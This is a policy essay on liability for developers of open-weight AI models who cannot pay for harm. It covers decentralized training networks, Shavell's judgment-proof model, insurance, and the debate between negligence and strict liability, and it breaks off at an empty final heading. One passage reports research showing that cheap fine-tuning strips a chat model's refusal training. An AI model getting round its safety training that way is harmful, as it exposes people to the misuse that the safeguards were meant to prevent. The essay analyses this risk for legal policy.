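# Liability for Open-Weight AI Models Whose Developers Cannot Pay for the Harm

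## Open-weight releases and the developers who cannot pay for harm

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights and a fairly short program make up the whole working model, so whoever has the files needs nothing more from the developer. Large companies publish many such models, and volunteers, small nonprofits and networks of strangers who pool their computers over the internet publish others. When a model contributes to harm, the victim's ordinary legal remedy is a claim for damages. The prospect of such a claim gives developers a reason to be careful, but that reason is much weaker for a developer who has almost no money or whom nobody can find.

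### What a release gives away

A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own computers, and users send requests to it. The company can log or refuse requests, close accounts, and fix the model when someone finds a fault. A developer that releases its weights can do none of this for downloaded copies. The copies run on users' hardware and send nothing back, so the developer cannot see what people do with them.

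The developer also cannot recall a released model. Deleting the files from the original site leaves existing copies intact, and people can share those copies again over BitTorrent, a protocol that lets downloaders' computers exchange pieces of a file without a central server. The website llama.garden lists AI models shared this way. It publishes the listings over Nostr, a set of independent message relays, and anyone can add a model or ask for someone to resume sharing a file.

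Recipients can also change the models they download. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and is usually far cheaper than training one from the start. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which such models read text), then turned it into a chat assistant with a further 14.8 billion, a little over one per cent as many. Fine-tuning can also remove safety training. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used one graphics processor and less than $200 to undo the refusal training of Meta's largest open chat model of the time. Afterwards it refused only about one per cent of harmful requests on two tests. Recipients may therefore be able to undo the original developer's safety work within a week of getting the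 model.

This is mostly a problem of timing for the law. A developer can filter the training data, test for dangerous abilities or decide to hold a model back only before releasing the weights. A lawsuit comes later, perhaps years later, and deters a developer only if the developer expected it when releasing the model.

### How a damages claim induces care

Suppose a planned release has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing $10 million of harm, and $20,000 of extra testing would halve that chance. The testing would reduce the expected harm by $50,000. A developer who will have to pay for all of the harm runs the tests because they lower its own expected bill by more than they cost, while a developer who will never pay saves $20,000 by skipping them. A developer's level of care is the money or effort it spends on precautions like these.

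Courts can make a developer pay for harm under two main rules. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A court would ask whether a sensible developer would have run the tests, and a developer that had run them would owe nothing even if harm followed. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. In theory, both rules lead developers to run the tests. They differ in who bears the losses that occur despite reasonable care, and in how much the victim has to prove about the developer's conduct.

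Both also assume that the developer can pay. A developer is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages a court would award. If the developer in the example owns $50,000, a court can take only that, and the victims bear the other $9.95 million. The economist Steven Shavell's 1986 model is the standard account of how being judgment-proof affects the care a party takes to avoid harm. A disappearing defendant may have plenty of money, but it avoids paying because nobody can identify or reach it.

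### Four kinds of developer

Much of the debate concerns open collectives, groups that build and release a model together without a well-funded company behind them. The term covers very different arrangements, and some developers who are hard to hold liable are not collectives.

One kind is the permissionless network, in which anyone may contribute computing power over the internet without approval. The best-known example is Subnet 3 of Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own token. Subnet 3 produced Covenant-72B in an effort led by a company called Covenant AI. According to *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run*, an article by the blockchain infrastructure vendor BlockEden.xyz, Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 and its founder sold about $10 million of the token. Contributors then restarted the subnet from the public code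 with no central operator, so a victim who went to court that spring could have found the network running without the company that had organised it.

A volunteer or nonprofit lab is easier to find. EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online chat group, published some of the strongest open language models of its day, and became a nonprofit institute in 2023. Its members were known, but it had little that a court could seize. Marin, an open research project at the organisation Open Athena, shows how large such efforts have become. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the project has ten full-time staff. In August 2026 it began training a model of 535 billion parameters, using computing power donated by the foundation of Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). A lab can train a very large model on donated computing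 time and still have no money for a claimant to collect.

A lone or anonymous fine-tuner alters somebody else's model and uploads the result, often under a pseudonym. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, did this under his own name in June 2022, when he fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J on posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racist abuse. He then used automated accounts to post thousands of the model's messages there. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, disabled the download, but copies kept circulating elsewhere.

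Victims may also struggle to collect from a solvent developer in a country where foreign judgments are hard to enforce. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on Hugging Face on 27 July 2026, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). Moonshot is solvent, but a victim who won in an American or European court might not be able to collect anything in China, and requiring developers to hold more assets would not change that.

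### What permissionless networks have trained

How much harm a network's model could do depends on how capable the model is, so the training record matters. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters. Each participating machine, or peer, trained a complete copy of the model for about 20 minutes at a time, then compressed the changes to its copy more than 146-fold and uploaded them. A validator program scored each upload on whether it lowered the model's prediction error on sample data. To catch peers that were copying, it also compared the gain on a peer's assigned data with the gain on other data. The validator picked at most 20 uploads each round, and every peer applied the average of those changes, so all of them began the next round with the same model. The exchange took about 70 seconds a round, so the hardware spent some 94.5 per cent of its time computing.

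Because the final weights come from averaging contributors' changes over thousands of rounds, a court could not assign any portion of the model to a particular contributor.

Press accounts disagree about the number of contributors, largely because the paper gives several counts. On average, 24.4 peers were submitting work at any one time, and the validator used the work of 16.9. At least 70 distinct peers took part over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues could give only a minimum because they counted blockchain identifiers, which can change owners, so the organisers do not know how many people built their model.

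Not all of these people were hobbyists, despite the talk of home internet connections. Each peer was expected to supply at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre processors. Cruz, whose company Macrocosmos is developing a rival system, writes in *Orion-100B* that renting a machine with eight of them costs about $50 an hour. At that price, and on the run's published timings, the contributing machines would have cost between one and two million dollars in total. No single participant had to pay the whole amount, but most of the peers had someone with money behind them.

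Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects. Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6. Covenant-72B trailed on some tests of everyday reasoning, such as HellaSwag, where it scored 80.6 against Llama 2's 84.3. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the model a bit old-fashioned for 2026 in his newsletter *ImportAI 449*. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so on these scores the network was roughly three years behind Meta.

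A second project used much less powerful hardware, mostly consumer graphics cards. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe Pluralis-8B, a model of 8.6 billion parameters that 330 contributor nodes helped to train on 500 billion tokens over 40 days in May and June 2026. The system split the model into seven consecutive stages and gave each node only one, so that cards far too small for the whole model could still contribute. Although nodes joined 669 times and dropped out 607 times, the run reached 63 per cent of the efficiency of a conventional data-centre setup.

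The network was "permissionless" in the sense that anyone could join, but a known company, Pluralis Research, ran the admission service. The service tested each newcomer's hardware, confirmed that its software was unmodified and could bar an account that misbehaved. Pluralis also kept the first and last stages of the model on its own machines throughout. It wants future networks to keep the weights where no participant can extract them. This would let a network keep control of its model, which is close to the opposite of an open-weight release.

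As of early December 2026, no larger permissionless training run seems to have finished since Covenant-72B. Cruz reports a 100-billion-parameter run, Orion-100B, but outsiders could not join it, and Macrocosmos stopped it after about two days because of the cost. After Covenant AI's departure, the people running Subnet 3 announced a trillion-parameter model for May 2026, but the model the subnet published in August was much smaller. The model's information page, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, gives its size as 8.6 billion parameters and says it came from a 70-day contest in which participants kept retraining the current best version and a challenger replaced it only after a statistically clear improvement.

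| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Who supplied the computing | Open to anyone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70 peers over the run, up to 20 per round | Yes | Finished by March 2026 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributor nodes plus Pluralis's own | Yes, after an automatic check | Finished June 2026 |
| Teutonic-I | 8.6 billion | Not published | Competing participants | Yes | Finished August 2026 |
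| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 rented processors | No | Stopped after about two days |

However, a model's size is a poor guide to its ability. Teutonic-I scored 75.3 per cent on MMLU, eight points above Covenant-72B, though it is about an eighth of the size. Its information page records no safety training and does not name the twelve datasets in the contest's data mix. A court would therefore have very little documentation for deciding whether anybody had taken reasonable care.

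### The gap to company models

In December 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing used for frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The largest active network was about 300 times smaller than a frontier data centre. Covenant-72B was still in training then, but its completion hardly changes the comparison. By a common rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, its training took 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³, operations. That is within the range of the earlier runs in Epoch's comparison, which used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³.

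By the same arithmetic, Marin's model, built with ten employees and a generous donor, takes far more computing than any model the blockchain networks of strangers have trained so far. Like many large models, it uses only some of its parameters for each token, 23 billion in this case, and Hall says the plan is to train it on 18 trillion tokens. That makes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times Covenant-72B's total.

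The networks are growing about 20 times larger each year, while the frontier is growing about 5 times. Epoch AI calculates that the networks would catch up in about five and a half years if both rates held, but it doubts that they will. Judging from the size of Bitcoin and of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, today's networks might grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, and Epoch thinks they are unlikely to catch up this decade. But if models become dangerous at some fixed level of ability, a network could still produce a dangerous one without catching up. It would reach that level later than the frontier did, and Epoch does not expect the networks to trail very far behind.

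For now, though, a developer with no money can get a capable model much more easily by downloading Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which is available to anyone. The *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. The model scored close to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Those were leading closed models in the summer of 2026, whereas the networks' best result so far is a comparison with Llama 2.

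Even in the compressed format in which Moonshot released them, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, which would nearly fill the memory of one of the eight-processor machines that Covenant's peers used. Fine-tuning needs more memory than running the model. A home computer is therefore not enough, but someone with a cloud account and a few thousand dollars could do it, and smaller corporate models need much less. So the likelier near-term danger from a poor developer is a modified corporate model, rather than one that a collective has trained from scratch. The company that released the original model is usually richer, though whether it should pay is disputed.

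### Harms on record

The clearest documented harms fit this pattern and involve image models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, published *How AI is being used to create child sexual abuse imagery* in October 2023. Its analysts counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. They examined 11,108 of these and judged 2,978 to be criminal under UK law. The offenders favoured openly released image generators, which they could adapt and run on their own machines without any company seeing their requests.

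In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found nearly 35,000 fine-tuned variants of image models on public sharing sites, each made to produce images of a particular identifiable person. Of the people targeted, 96 per cent were women. Users had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times since late 2022. The base models, such as Stable Diffusion, came mostly from funded companies and their academic partners, while individual users uploaded the variants. A woman who discovers a variant made to depict her will often know only the uploader's username, and the uploader may have little money to pay damages.

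## Why a developer with few assets takes too little care

Someone with $30,000 loses no more from a $100,000 judgment than from a $30,000 one. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, built a mathematical model on this observation. His main example was an electric utility deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. The model applies to anyone who could cause more harm than they can pay for and who could make that harm less likely.

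Software makes it easy for a company with few assets to cause more harm than it can pay for. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies Shavell's reasoning to young companies that sell automated legal help. They can serve thousands of users at low cost, so a systematic error could cause losses far beyond their assets. The developer of an open-weight model does not even pay to serve its users, because they run the copies themselves.

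### The model

Let x be the developer's level of care, valued in dollars. The chance of harm, p(x), falls as care increases, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The harm, h, has a fixed size. Leaving aside the benefits of the release, its expected cost to the developer and the victims together is

x + p(x)h.

The best level of care minimizes this sum. Extra care is worth its cost until the next dollar spent on it would reduce expected harm by exactly one dollar. This happens when −p′(x)h = 1, where p′(x) is the rate at which the chance of harm changes as care rises.

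Now suppose that the developer owns assets worth y and faces strict liability. If harm occurs, it pays the whole amount or everything it has, whichever is less. It therefore minimises

x + p(x) · min(y, h),

where min(y, h) is the smaller of its assets and the harm. A developer that could pay in full minimises the same sum as before and takes the best level of care. A poorer developer stops earlier, at −p′(x)y = 1. With assets of $200,000 and a possible harm of $1 billion, it stops when another dollar of care would still prevent $5,000 of expected harm. If even the first dollar would prevent less than that, it takes no care at all.

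Negligence gives developers a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a developer who takes reasonable care (defined in the model as the best level of care) owes nothing, whereas under strict liability that care only makes a payment less likely. Shavell proved that developers need fewer assets before they take the best level of care under negligence than under strict liability. Developers with too few assets to reach even the lower threshold behave the same way under both rules.

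In the economic model, care is effort, such as evenings volunteers spend testing. This effort has a dollar value but does not use up the developer's money, so a court could take just as much from the developer after testing as before.

### A worked example

Suppose a group is about to release a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm. Testing would take effort worth $500,000 and cut the chance to 0.4 per cent. Expected harm would fall from $10 million to $4 million, so testing would save $6 million, or $5.5 million after its own cost.

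A collective with $200,000 in assets receives very little of this gain. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $2,000 (1 per cent of its assets) if it skips the tests and $800 if it runs them, so testing saves it $1,200. Under negligence, testing saves it the full $2,000. Both savings are far below $500,000.

Under strict liability, testing saves the developer 0.6 per cent of its assets, so it becomes worthwhile once the developer owns about $83 million and the saving reaches $500,000. Under negligence, testing saves 1 per cent, so it becomes worthwhile at $50 million.

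| Developer's assets | Saving from testing under strict liability | Saving from testing under negligence | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $1,200 | $2,000 | Under neither rule |
| $10 million | $60,000 | $100,000 | Under neither rule |
| $60 million | $360,000 | $600,000 | Only under negligence |
| $100 million | $600,000 | $1 million | Under both rules |
| $1 billion | $6 million | $10 million | Under both rules |

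The choice between the two rules changes the decision to test only for developers with assets between $50 million and $83 million. The collective would need 250 times its assets to reach even $50 million.

The advantage of negligence may be even smaller, because a careless defendant can escape liability by showing that the harm would have happened anyway, as Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*. In the example, testing would prevent only six harmful outcomes in every ten. A developer that skipped the tests would expect to pay only for those six, so testing would save it 0.6 per cent of its assets, the same as under strict liability. The negligence threshold would rise to $83 million.

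This result assumes that courts can tell which harms testing would have prevented. A court that cannot tell might ask only whether testing would more likely than not have prevented the harm. With a six-in-ten chance that it would have, the answer would always be yes, so the careless developer would lose every case and the threshold would return to $50 million.

### Too many risky releases

Having few assets also distorts a developer's decision whether to release a model at all. With the best level of care, the example release has an expected cost of $4.5 million, made up of $500,000 for testing and $4 million of remaining harm. It is worth making only if its benefits exceed that amount. The collective, which will not test, expects to lose only $2,000. It will therefore release the model if it gains more than $2,000 in benefit, even if that benefit is only the satisfaction of seeing its work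 used, and impose $10 million of expected harm on other people.

Negligence does not solve this problem even for rich developers. A rich developer that tests its model owes nothing afterwards, so it releases whenever its own benefit exceeds $500,000, and victims bear the remaining $4 million of expected harm. Strict liability would make the same developer count the full $4.5 million, so it is better at discouraging releases that are not worth their risks when developers can pay. An untested release costs the collective an expected $2,000 under either rule.

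### Why poor developers do not buy insurance

Liability insurance could pay the victims, but a developer whose assets fall well short of the harm has little reason to buy it. To break even, an insurer must charge the expected payout, so full cover for the untested release would cost $10 million, which the collective could not raise. Without cover, the collective expects to lose only $2,000, so about 99.98 per cent of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims.

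A smaller policy would not protect the collective's assets either, because insurance protects a developer's own money only if it covers nearly the whole claim. Suppose the collective paid $10,000 for $1 million of cover. If the harm occurred, the insurer would pay $1 million, but the victims would still have claims for $999 million, and the court would take the collective's remaining assets.

Some people buy insurance because they dislike risk, even when the premium exceeds their expected loss. Shavell found that dislike of risk leads a party to buy liability insurance only if its assets exceed a critical level, which depends on how strongly it dislikes risk. A developer that cares only about average outcomes never buys cover against a harm larger than its assets. If satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth, a common textbook assumption, a developer facing a fixed 1 per cent chance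 of the $1 billion harm would buy full cover only if it owned at least about $500 million.

The critical level is higher when insurers cannot observe how much care a developer takes. Insurers then expect policyholders to take less care, which economists call moral hazard, and offer only partial cover, which is worth less to the buyer. Under negligence, no developer in the simple model buys insurance, because it can avoid liability by taking reasonable care. Real courts are less predictable, and Shavell accepts that some developers who dislike risk might insure against a mistaken verdict. Because voluntary insurance fails where it would help victims most, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examined rules that would require insurance or a minimum level of assets.

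### Developers whom nobody can find

Early papers treated the disappearing-defendant problem as the same thing as being judgment-proof, and Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separated the two. Low assets put a ceiling on what the developer pays. A low chance of detection scales the whole expected bill down. If victims find the developer and win their case only a fraction a of the time, the developer minimises

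x + a · p(x) · min(y, h).

If a developer with more than $1 billion releases the example model anonymously and has a chance a of having to pay, testing saves it a × $6 million under strict liability and a × $10 million under negligence. It will run the tests only if a is at least about 8 per cent under strict liability, or 5 per cent under negligence. Below 5 per cent, testing is not worthwhile under either rule, however wealthy the developer is.

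A developer that is both poor and hard to find has even less reason to test its model. If it has a one-in-ten chance of having to pay, the assets needed to make testing worthwhile rise tenfold, to about $833 million under strict liability and $500 million under negligence. For the collective with $200,000 in assets, the savings from testing fall to $120 and $200, respectively.

In this simple setting, the collective takes the same care as a developer with $1 billion and a one-in-5,000 chance of having to pay, but the remedies differ. In principle, courts can offset a low chance of detection by raising damages. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, note that dividing damages by the chance of paying restores the right incentive. If victims succeed one time in ten, a court would award ten times the harm, or $10 billion in the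 example, so the remedy works only on developers with that much money. A larger award would not make the collective take more care, because it already stands to lose everything.

The two problems also produce different behaviour when care reduces the size of the harm but not its likelihood. Suppose a developer could spend $500,000 to give security teams early access to the model, and their preparations would cut the possible harm from $1 billion to $100 million, with the chance of harm still at 1 per cent. A rich developer with a one-in-ten chance of having to pay would still save an expected $900,000 under strict liability, so it would arrange the early access. The collective would save nothing, because it would lose its $200,000 at either level of harm.

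Even a developer with $120 million would skip early access under strict liability, although it could pay in full for the reduced harm. With early access, it would expect to lose $1.5 million, made up of $500,000 of effort and $1 million in damages. Without early access, it would expect to lose $1.2 million, and victims would bear the rest of the harm. Early access becomes worthwhile for the developer only once it owns $150 million.

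A negligence rule lowers that figure to $50 million, and the argument about causation does not raise it again here. Skipping early access would add $900 million to the harm, so a developer with $50 million would lose everything even if a court subtracted the $100 million that would have occurred anyway. The case for a negligence rule is therefore stronger for precautions that contain harm than for those that prevent it, though the collective's assets are far below both thresholds.

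### When care and lawsuits cost money

Some care costs money, such as renting processors for safety tests or paying outside experts. A court cannot take money that the developer has already spent on care. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that a developer at risk of bankruptcy may therefore take too much care as well as too little.

A developer that cannot pay in full minimises x + p(x)(y − x), where x is its spending on care, p(x) is the probability of harm, and y is its assets before that spending. An extra dollar of care costs it only 1 − p(x) dollars, because it would have lost that dollar anyway if harm occurred. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, describe the difference of p(x) dollars as a subsidy to care. Victims pay for the subsidy, since they collect less if harm occurs.

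For unlikely harms the subsidy is tiny. After testing, the example release has a 0.4 per cent chance of causing harm, so the subsidy on $500,000 of testing is worth $2,000. It lowers the strict-liability threshold from $83.3 million to $83.0 million. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that strict liability induces more care than negligence when care costs money. In the example, if courts excuse harm that testing would not have prevented, the negligence threshold stays at $83.3 million, so strict liability induces more care than negligence for very few developers.

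Excessive care is mostly a problem for developers that can almost afford to pay for the harm. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) showed that it arises only with precautions that make harm less likely. If $500,000 were the best amount to spend on testing and the developer could adjust its spending in small steps, the subsidy would push spending above that amount only once the developer owned about $996.5 million. The paper also found that a developer may take too much care to prevent an accident and none to limit its damage. This can happen even when care takes effort but no money, but only if the developer has substantial assets, more than the harm that would remain after good containment.

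The problem is worse for very poor developers when care costs money. A collective with $200,000 cannot buy $500,000 of testing, even if it wants to. Treating care as effort is generous to such a group because it ignores this limit, and even under that assumption the group does not test.

Legal costs can also deter victims from suing. In Miceli and Segerson's model, a defendant pays its own lawyers first and the victim collects from what remains. Suppose the collective would spend $120,000 defending a case and the victim would spend $80,000 bringing it. The victim would then gain nothing by winning, so nobody would sue and the collective would expect to pay nothing. Disputes over $1 billion usually cost far more than this to litigate.

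Miceli and Segerson add that a somewhat richer developer may spend heavily on care so that it has too little money left to be worth suing. Spending the same money on a larger training run would protect it from lawsuits equally well without making anyone safer.

### Motives and benefits outside the model

The developer in Shavell's model cares only about its own wealth. Many people who build open models also care about strangers, or at least about what others think of them. Deffains and Fluet (2009), in *Legal Liability when Individuals Have Moral Concerns*, added both motives to the standard accident model. In their model, injurers feel guilty about harm they have not compensated, and they lose esteem when people learn they caused it. Without legal liability, these motives lead injurers to take some care, but less than the best level.

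Guilt is not limited by the value of a developer's assets, so it can do a great deal to encourage care where liability does not. In the worked example, $500,000 of testing prevents $6 million of expected harm. A developer that gave strangers' losses one-twelfth of the weight it gave its own would run the tests even if no court could hold it liable. Deffains and Fluet assumed that injurers had enough money to compensate their victims, so this calculation extends their idea beyond the cases they analysed. It suggests that a poor developer with a modest conscience may take more care than a slightly richer one with no conscience.

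Reputation is less dependable, because it works only if people learn who caused the harm. In Deffains and Fluet's model, only conscience restrains an injurer whose part in the harm never becomes public. An uploader can hide their part in much the same way by using a throwaway username. Kilcher released his 4chan model under his own name, so a public identity does not guarantee restraint either. A reckless release may even improve a developer's standing among people who want models without safety training.

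A law whose financial penalties are too weak to deter anyone might still strengthen these motives. Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019) tested this in *Laws and Norms* with 196 participants in Québec and Strasbourg. In groups of four, each player chose between a harmless action that paid 6 tokens and a harmful one that paid between 14 and 22 but cost the other three players 12 tokens in total. Some groups had no liability rule. In others, players had to compensate those they harmed, either every time the rule applied or only half the time.

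When losses were compensated only half the time, a purely selfish player would still have chosen the harmful action in every round. But the players gave more weight to other people's uncompensated losses under a liability rule than without one, and the effect seemed stronger under strict liability than under negligence. Weak strict liability also discouraged some harmful actions whose benefits exceeded the losses they caused.

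The experiment gives some reason to keep liability rules even for developers who could never pay in full. However, players under its weak rules still expected to pay up to half the harm they caused, while a collective with $200,000 would pay at most one five-thousandth of a $1 billion harm. A rule that recovers so little may not have the same moral effect, and developers may not respond as players risking a few tokens in a laboratory did.

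The problem is also worse in a collective because a permissionless network may have dozens of contributors and nobody in charge of safety, whereas the economic model has a single decision-maker. Suppose the group's $200,000 comes from 20 people who each have $10,000 at stake. Under strict liability, a contributor who did all the testing alone would save only $60 of their own money. The other 19 would save the remaining $1,140, so each contributor has a reason to leave the testing to somebody else.

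Finally, the basic model assumes that the developer receives all the benefits of its activity. This fits an electric utility better than a group that gives its work away. Suppose the example release is worth $20 million in total, with $1 million going to the developer and the rest to strangers. With testing, the release costs $4.5 million and produces a net gain of $15.5 million. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would cancel it, because the cost exceeds its own $1 million benefit. The collective, which cannot pay for all the harm, would release without testing, for a net gain of $10 million. Society as a whole would be better off than under full liability, though $5.5 million worse off than if the collective had tested. But if the same release were worth only $5 million in total, releasing it untested would produce a net loss of $5 million, and the collective would still release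 it.

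## The view that ordinary negligence law should cover open releases

A victim can sue the developer of an open-weight model without a new statute. Under US tort law, the law on compensation for injuries, everyone must take reasonable care not to hurt other people or damage their property. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that AI developers already owe this duty. If a developer releases a model without checking whether it can write destructive computer worms, and a criminal uses it to write one, the developer may owe damages to the owners of the infected machines.

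Some legal scholars want courts to apply the ordinary duty of reasonable care to open releases, with no exemption for developers who give their work away. Judges can do this now, without waiting for legislation, and a volunteer lab that takes sensible precautions would have a defence that it would lack under strict liability.

The duty has gaps, however. Musser (2025) writes in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* that developers generally do not have to compensate others for the economic injuries that bad code causes. A firm might therefore have no claim if a cyberattack halts its sales for a week but damages no property. Courts also disagree about how far a manufacturer must guard against criminal misuse.

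Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that a developer has a better excuse for misuse when somebody else has fine-tuned the model and substantially changed its behaviour. But the excuse depends on the change being hard to foresee, and it has been publicly known since 2023 that safety training can be removed cheaply. A court could well decide that developers should expect this.

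### Donated food, blood and code

Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026) that an open-source exemption from liability revives charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from lawsuits. In his view, releasing a model does not excuse carelessness, even if the release is generous and useful.

According to Choi's *Tainted Source Code* (2025), Massachusetts adopted charitable immunity in 1876, and about forty states had it by 1938. Most abandoned it from the 1940s onwards. In 1942 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. found it strange that individuals had to pay for the harm they caused by helping someone carelessly, but charitable institutions did not.

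As the immunity faded, lawmakers began to worry that fear of lawsuits would discourage food donations. California passed a law to protect food donors in 1977, and within ten years every state had one. A federal act followed in 1996. It protects people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, unless they commit gross negligence (especially bad carelessness) or intentional misconduct.

Liability for infected blood has a similar history. A few early courts applied strict liability, as they did for bad food. Nearly every state then passed a law ruling this out, because patients needed transfusions and no test could detect every infection. But these laws left negligence claims in place. Choi argues that lawmakers therefore kept some duty of care even for donations that people badly needed.

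He thinks code is more like blood than food, partly because skilled maintainers are scarce. He leans towards the standard that courts apply to doctors, which compares a defendant's conduct with accepted practice in the field. That standard suits a field whose experts disagree, but it would do little good if most open developers skipped safety tests. The blood industry had a cheap way to remove hepatitis B from plasma in the late 1960s but did not commonly use it until the early 1980s. Some courts later let juries find that the whole industry's practice was careless.

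The analogy to charities and donors is good evidence that giving something away does not cancel the duty of care, but weaker evidence that the duty would make a poor developer careful. One reason courts gave up charitable immunity was that charities could by then buy cheap liability insurance, whereas a developer with few assets has little reason to buy any. A 2006 review that Choi cites found no documented lawsuit against a food donor. Patients who received infected blood mostly sued blood banks and hospitals, since they were unlikely to collect much from an individual donor.

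Choi concedes that many open-source contributors could not pay damages, but he would still impose the duty on them. He draws an analogy to patent law, where a person can be liable for encouraging infringement only if someone has infringed. Similarly, a finding that a contributor was careless could support a claim against someone richer. He also hopes that the risk of liability would discourage casual amateurs and make dedicated maintainers more professional.

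### Releases with no commercial motive

Products liability, the branch of tort law that covers defective goods, imposes strict liability in some cases. But as Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it applies only to those in the business of selling or distributing products. That arguably includes a company that gives a model away to increase demand for its other services, but it almost certainly excludes a group that releases a model with no commercial motive.

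Negligence has no such limit. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, imagines a teenager who downloads an open model and harms himself because the model encouraged it, after the developer failed to test for this behaviour. If the developer had no commercial motive, the family would have no products liability claim. It could still sue for negligence unless the court decided to create an exception. (EU product-liability law likewise leaves out open-source software that people supply outside any commercial activity.)

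Commercial and non-commercial releases may be hard to tell apart when models are trained on permissionless networks. Bittensor, for example, pays contributors in a token they can sell, so the people behind a model trained there would struggle to show that money played no part.

Courts could extend products liability to non-commercial releases, but Ramakrishnan warns that this would make too many people liable. The doctrine applies to everyone in the chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who put a downloaded model into a free app could become liable for its defects. It also focuses juries on a product's design. But training finds a model's weights by automated trial and error, and the victim's real complaint may be that the developer tested too little before publishing them. A jury in a negligence trial can consider that complaint directly.

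### The argument for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, also a law professor, thinks negligence law is too lenient on AI developers. In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), he compares building advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities to which the law already applies strict liability.

He objects that courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. When a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. A court might likewise ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have released the model. Since nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, a developer could follow every accepted practice and still release a dangerous model.

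Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find it careless to do an activity at all. In a 1951 English case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to take. A developer who argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour would give the jury a reason to ask why it had released the model.

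The rich developers discussed earlier test their models and then release them regardless of the remaining risk to others. If courts were willing to judge the release as well as the testing, these developers would also have to show that the release was worth that risk. Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes refuse to consider such questions, so negligence law would solve only part of the problem.

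He also objects that strict liability charges developers for all the harm, although much of the benefit goes to strangers. It can therefore stop releases that would leave society better off, as with the $20 million release described earlier. A court applying negligence could count the benefits to strangers. Weil would rather subsidise those benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that even a heavily subsidised developer would restrict any model ability that might lead to a claim, including those that most people use harmlessly.

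Weil also argues that victims will struggle to show that the missing tests would have prevented their injuries, but Ramakrishnan points to cases in which judges relaxed this requirement because the defendant had clearly been careless. If courts did the same for open releases, the asset threshold for testing in the earlier example would stay at $50 million.

An open release also makes it harder to prove which model a criminal used, because the developer keeps no logs. That difficulty gives developers a reason to choose open release under either rule. Under negligence, though, a court can hold against the developer its choice of a riskier kind of release.

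US courts seem unlikely to adopt strict liability for open releases without legislation. They have generally refused to impose it on people who sell or hand over dangerous things, such as guns. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, similarly predicts in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers in general, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. A legislature could still choose strict liability, so the argument over incentives still matters.

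### Incentives close to bankruptcy

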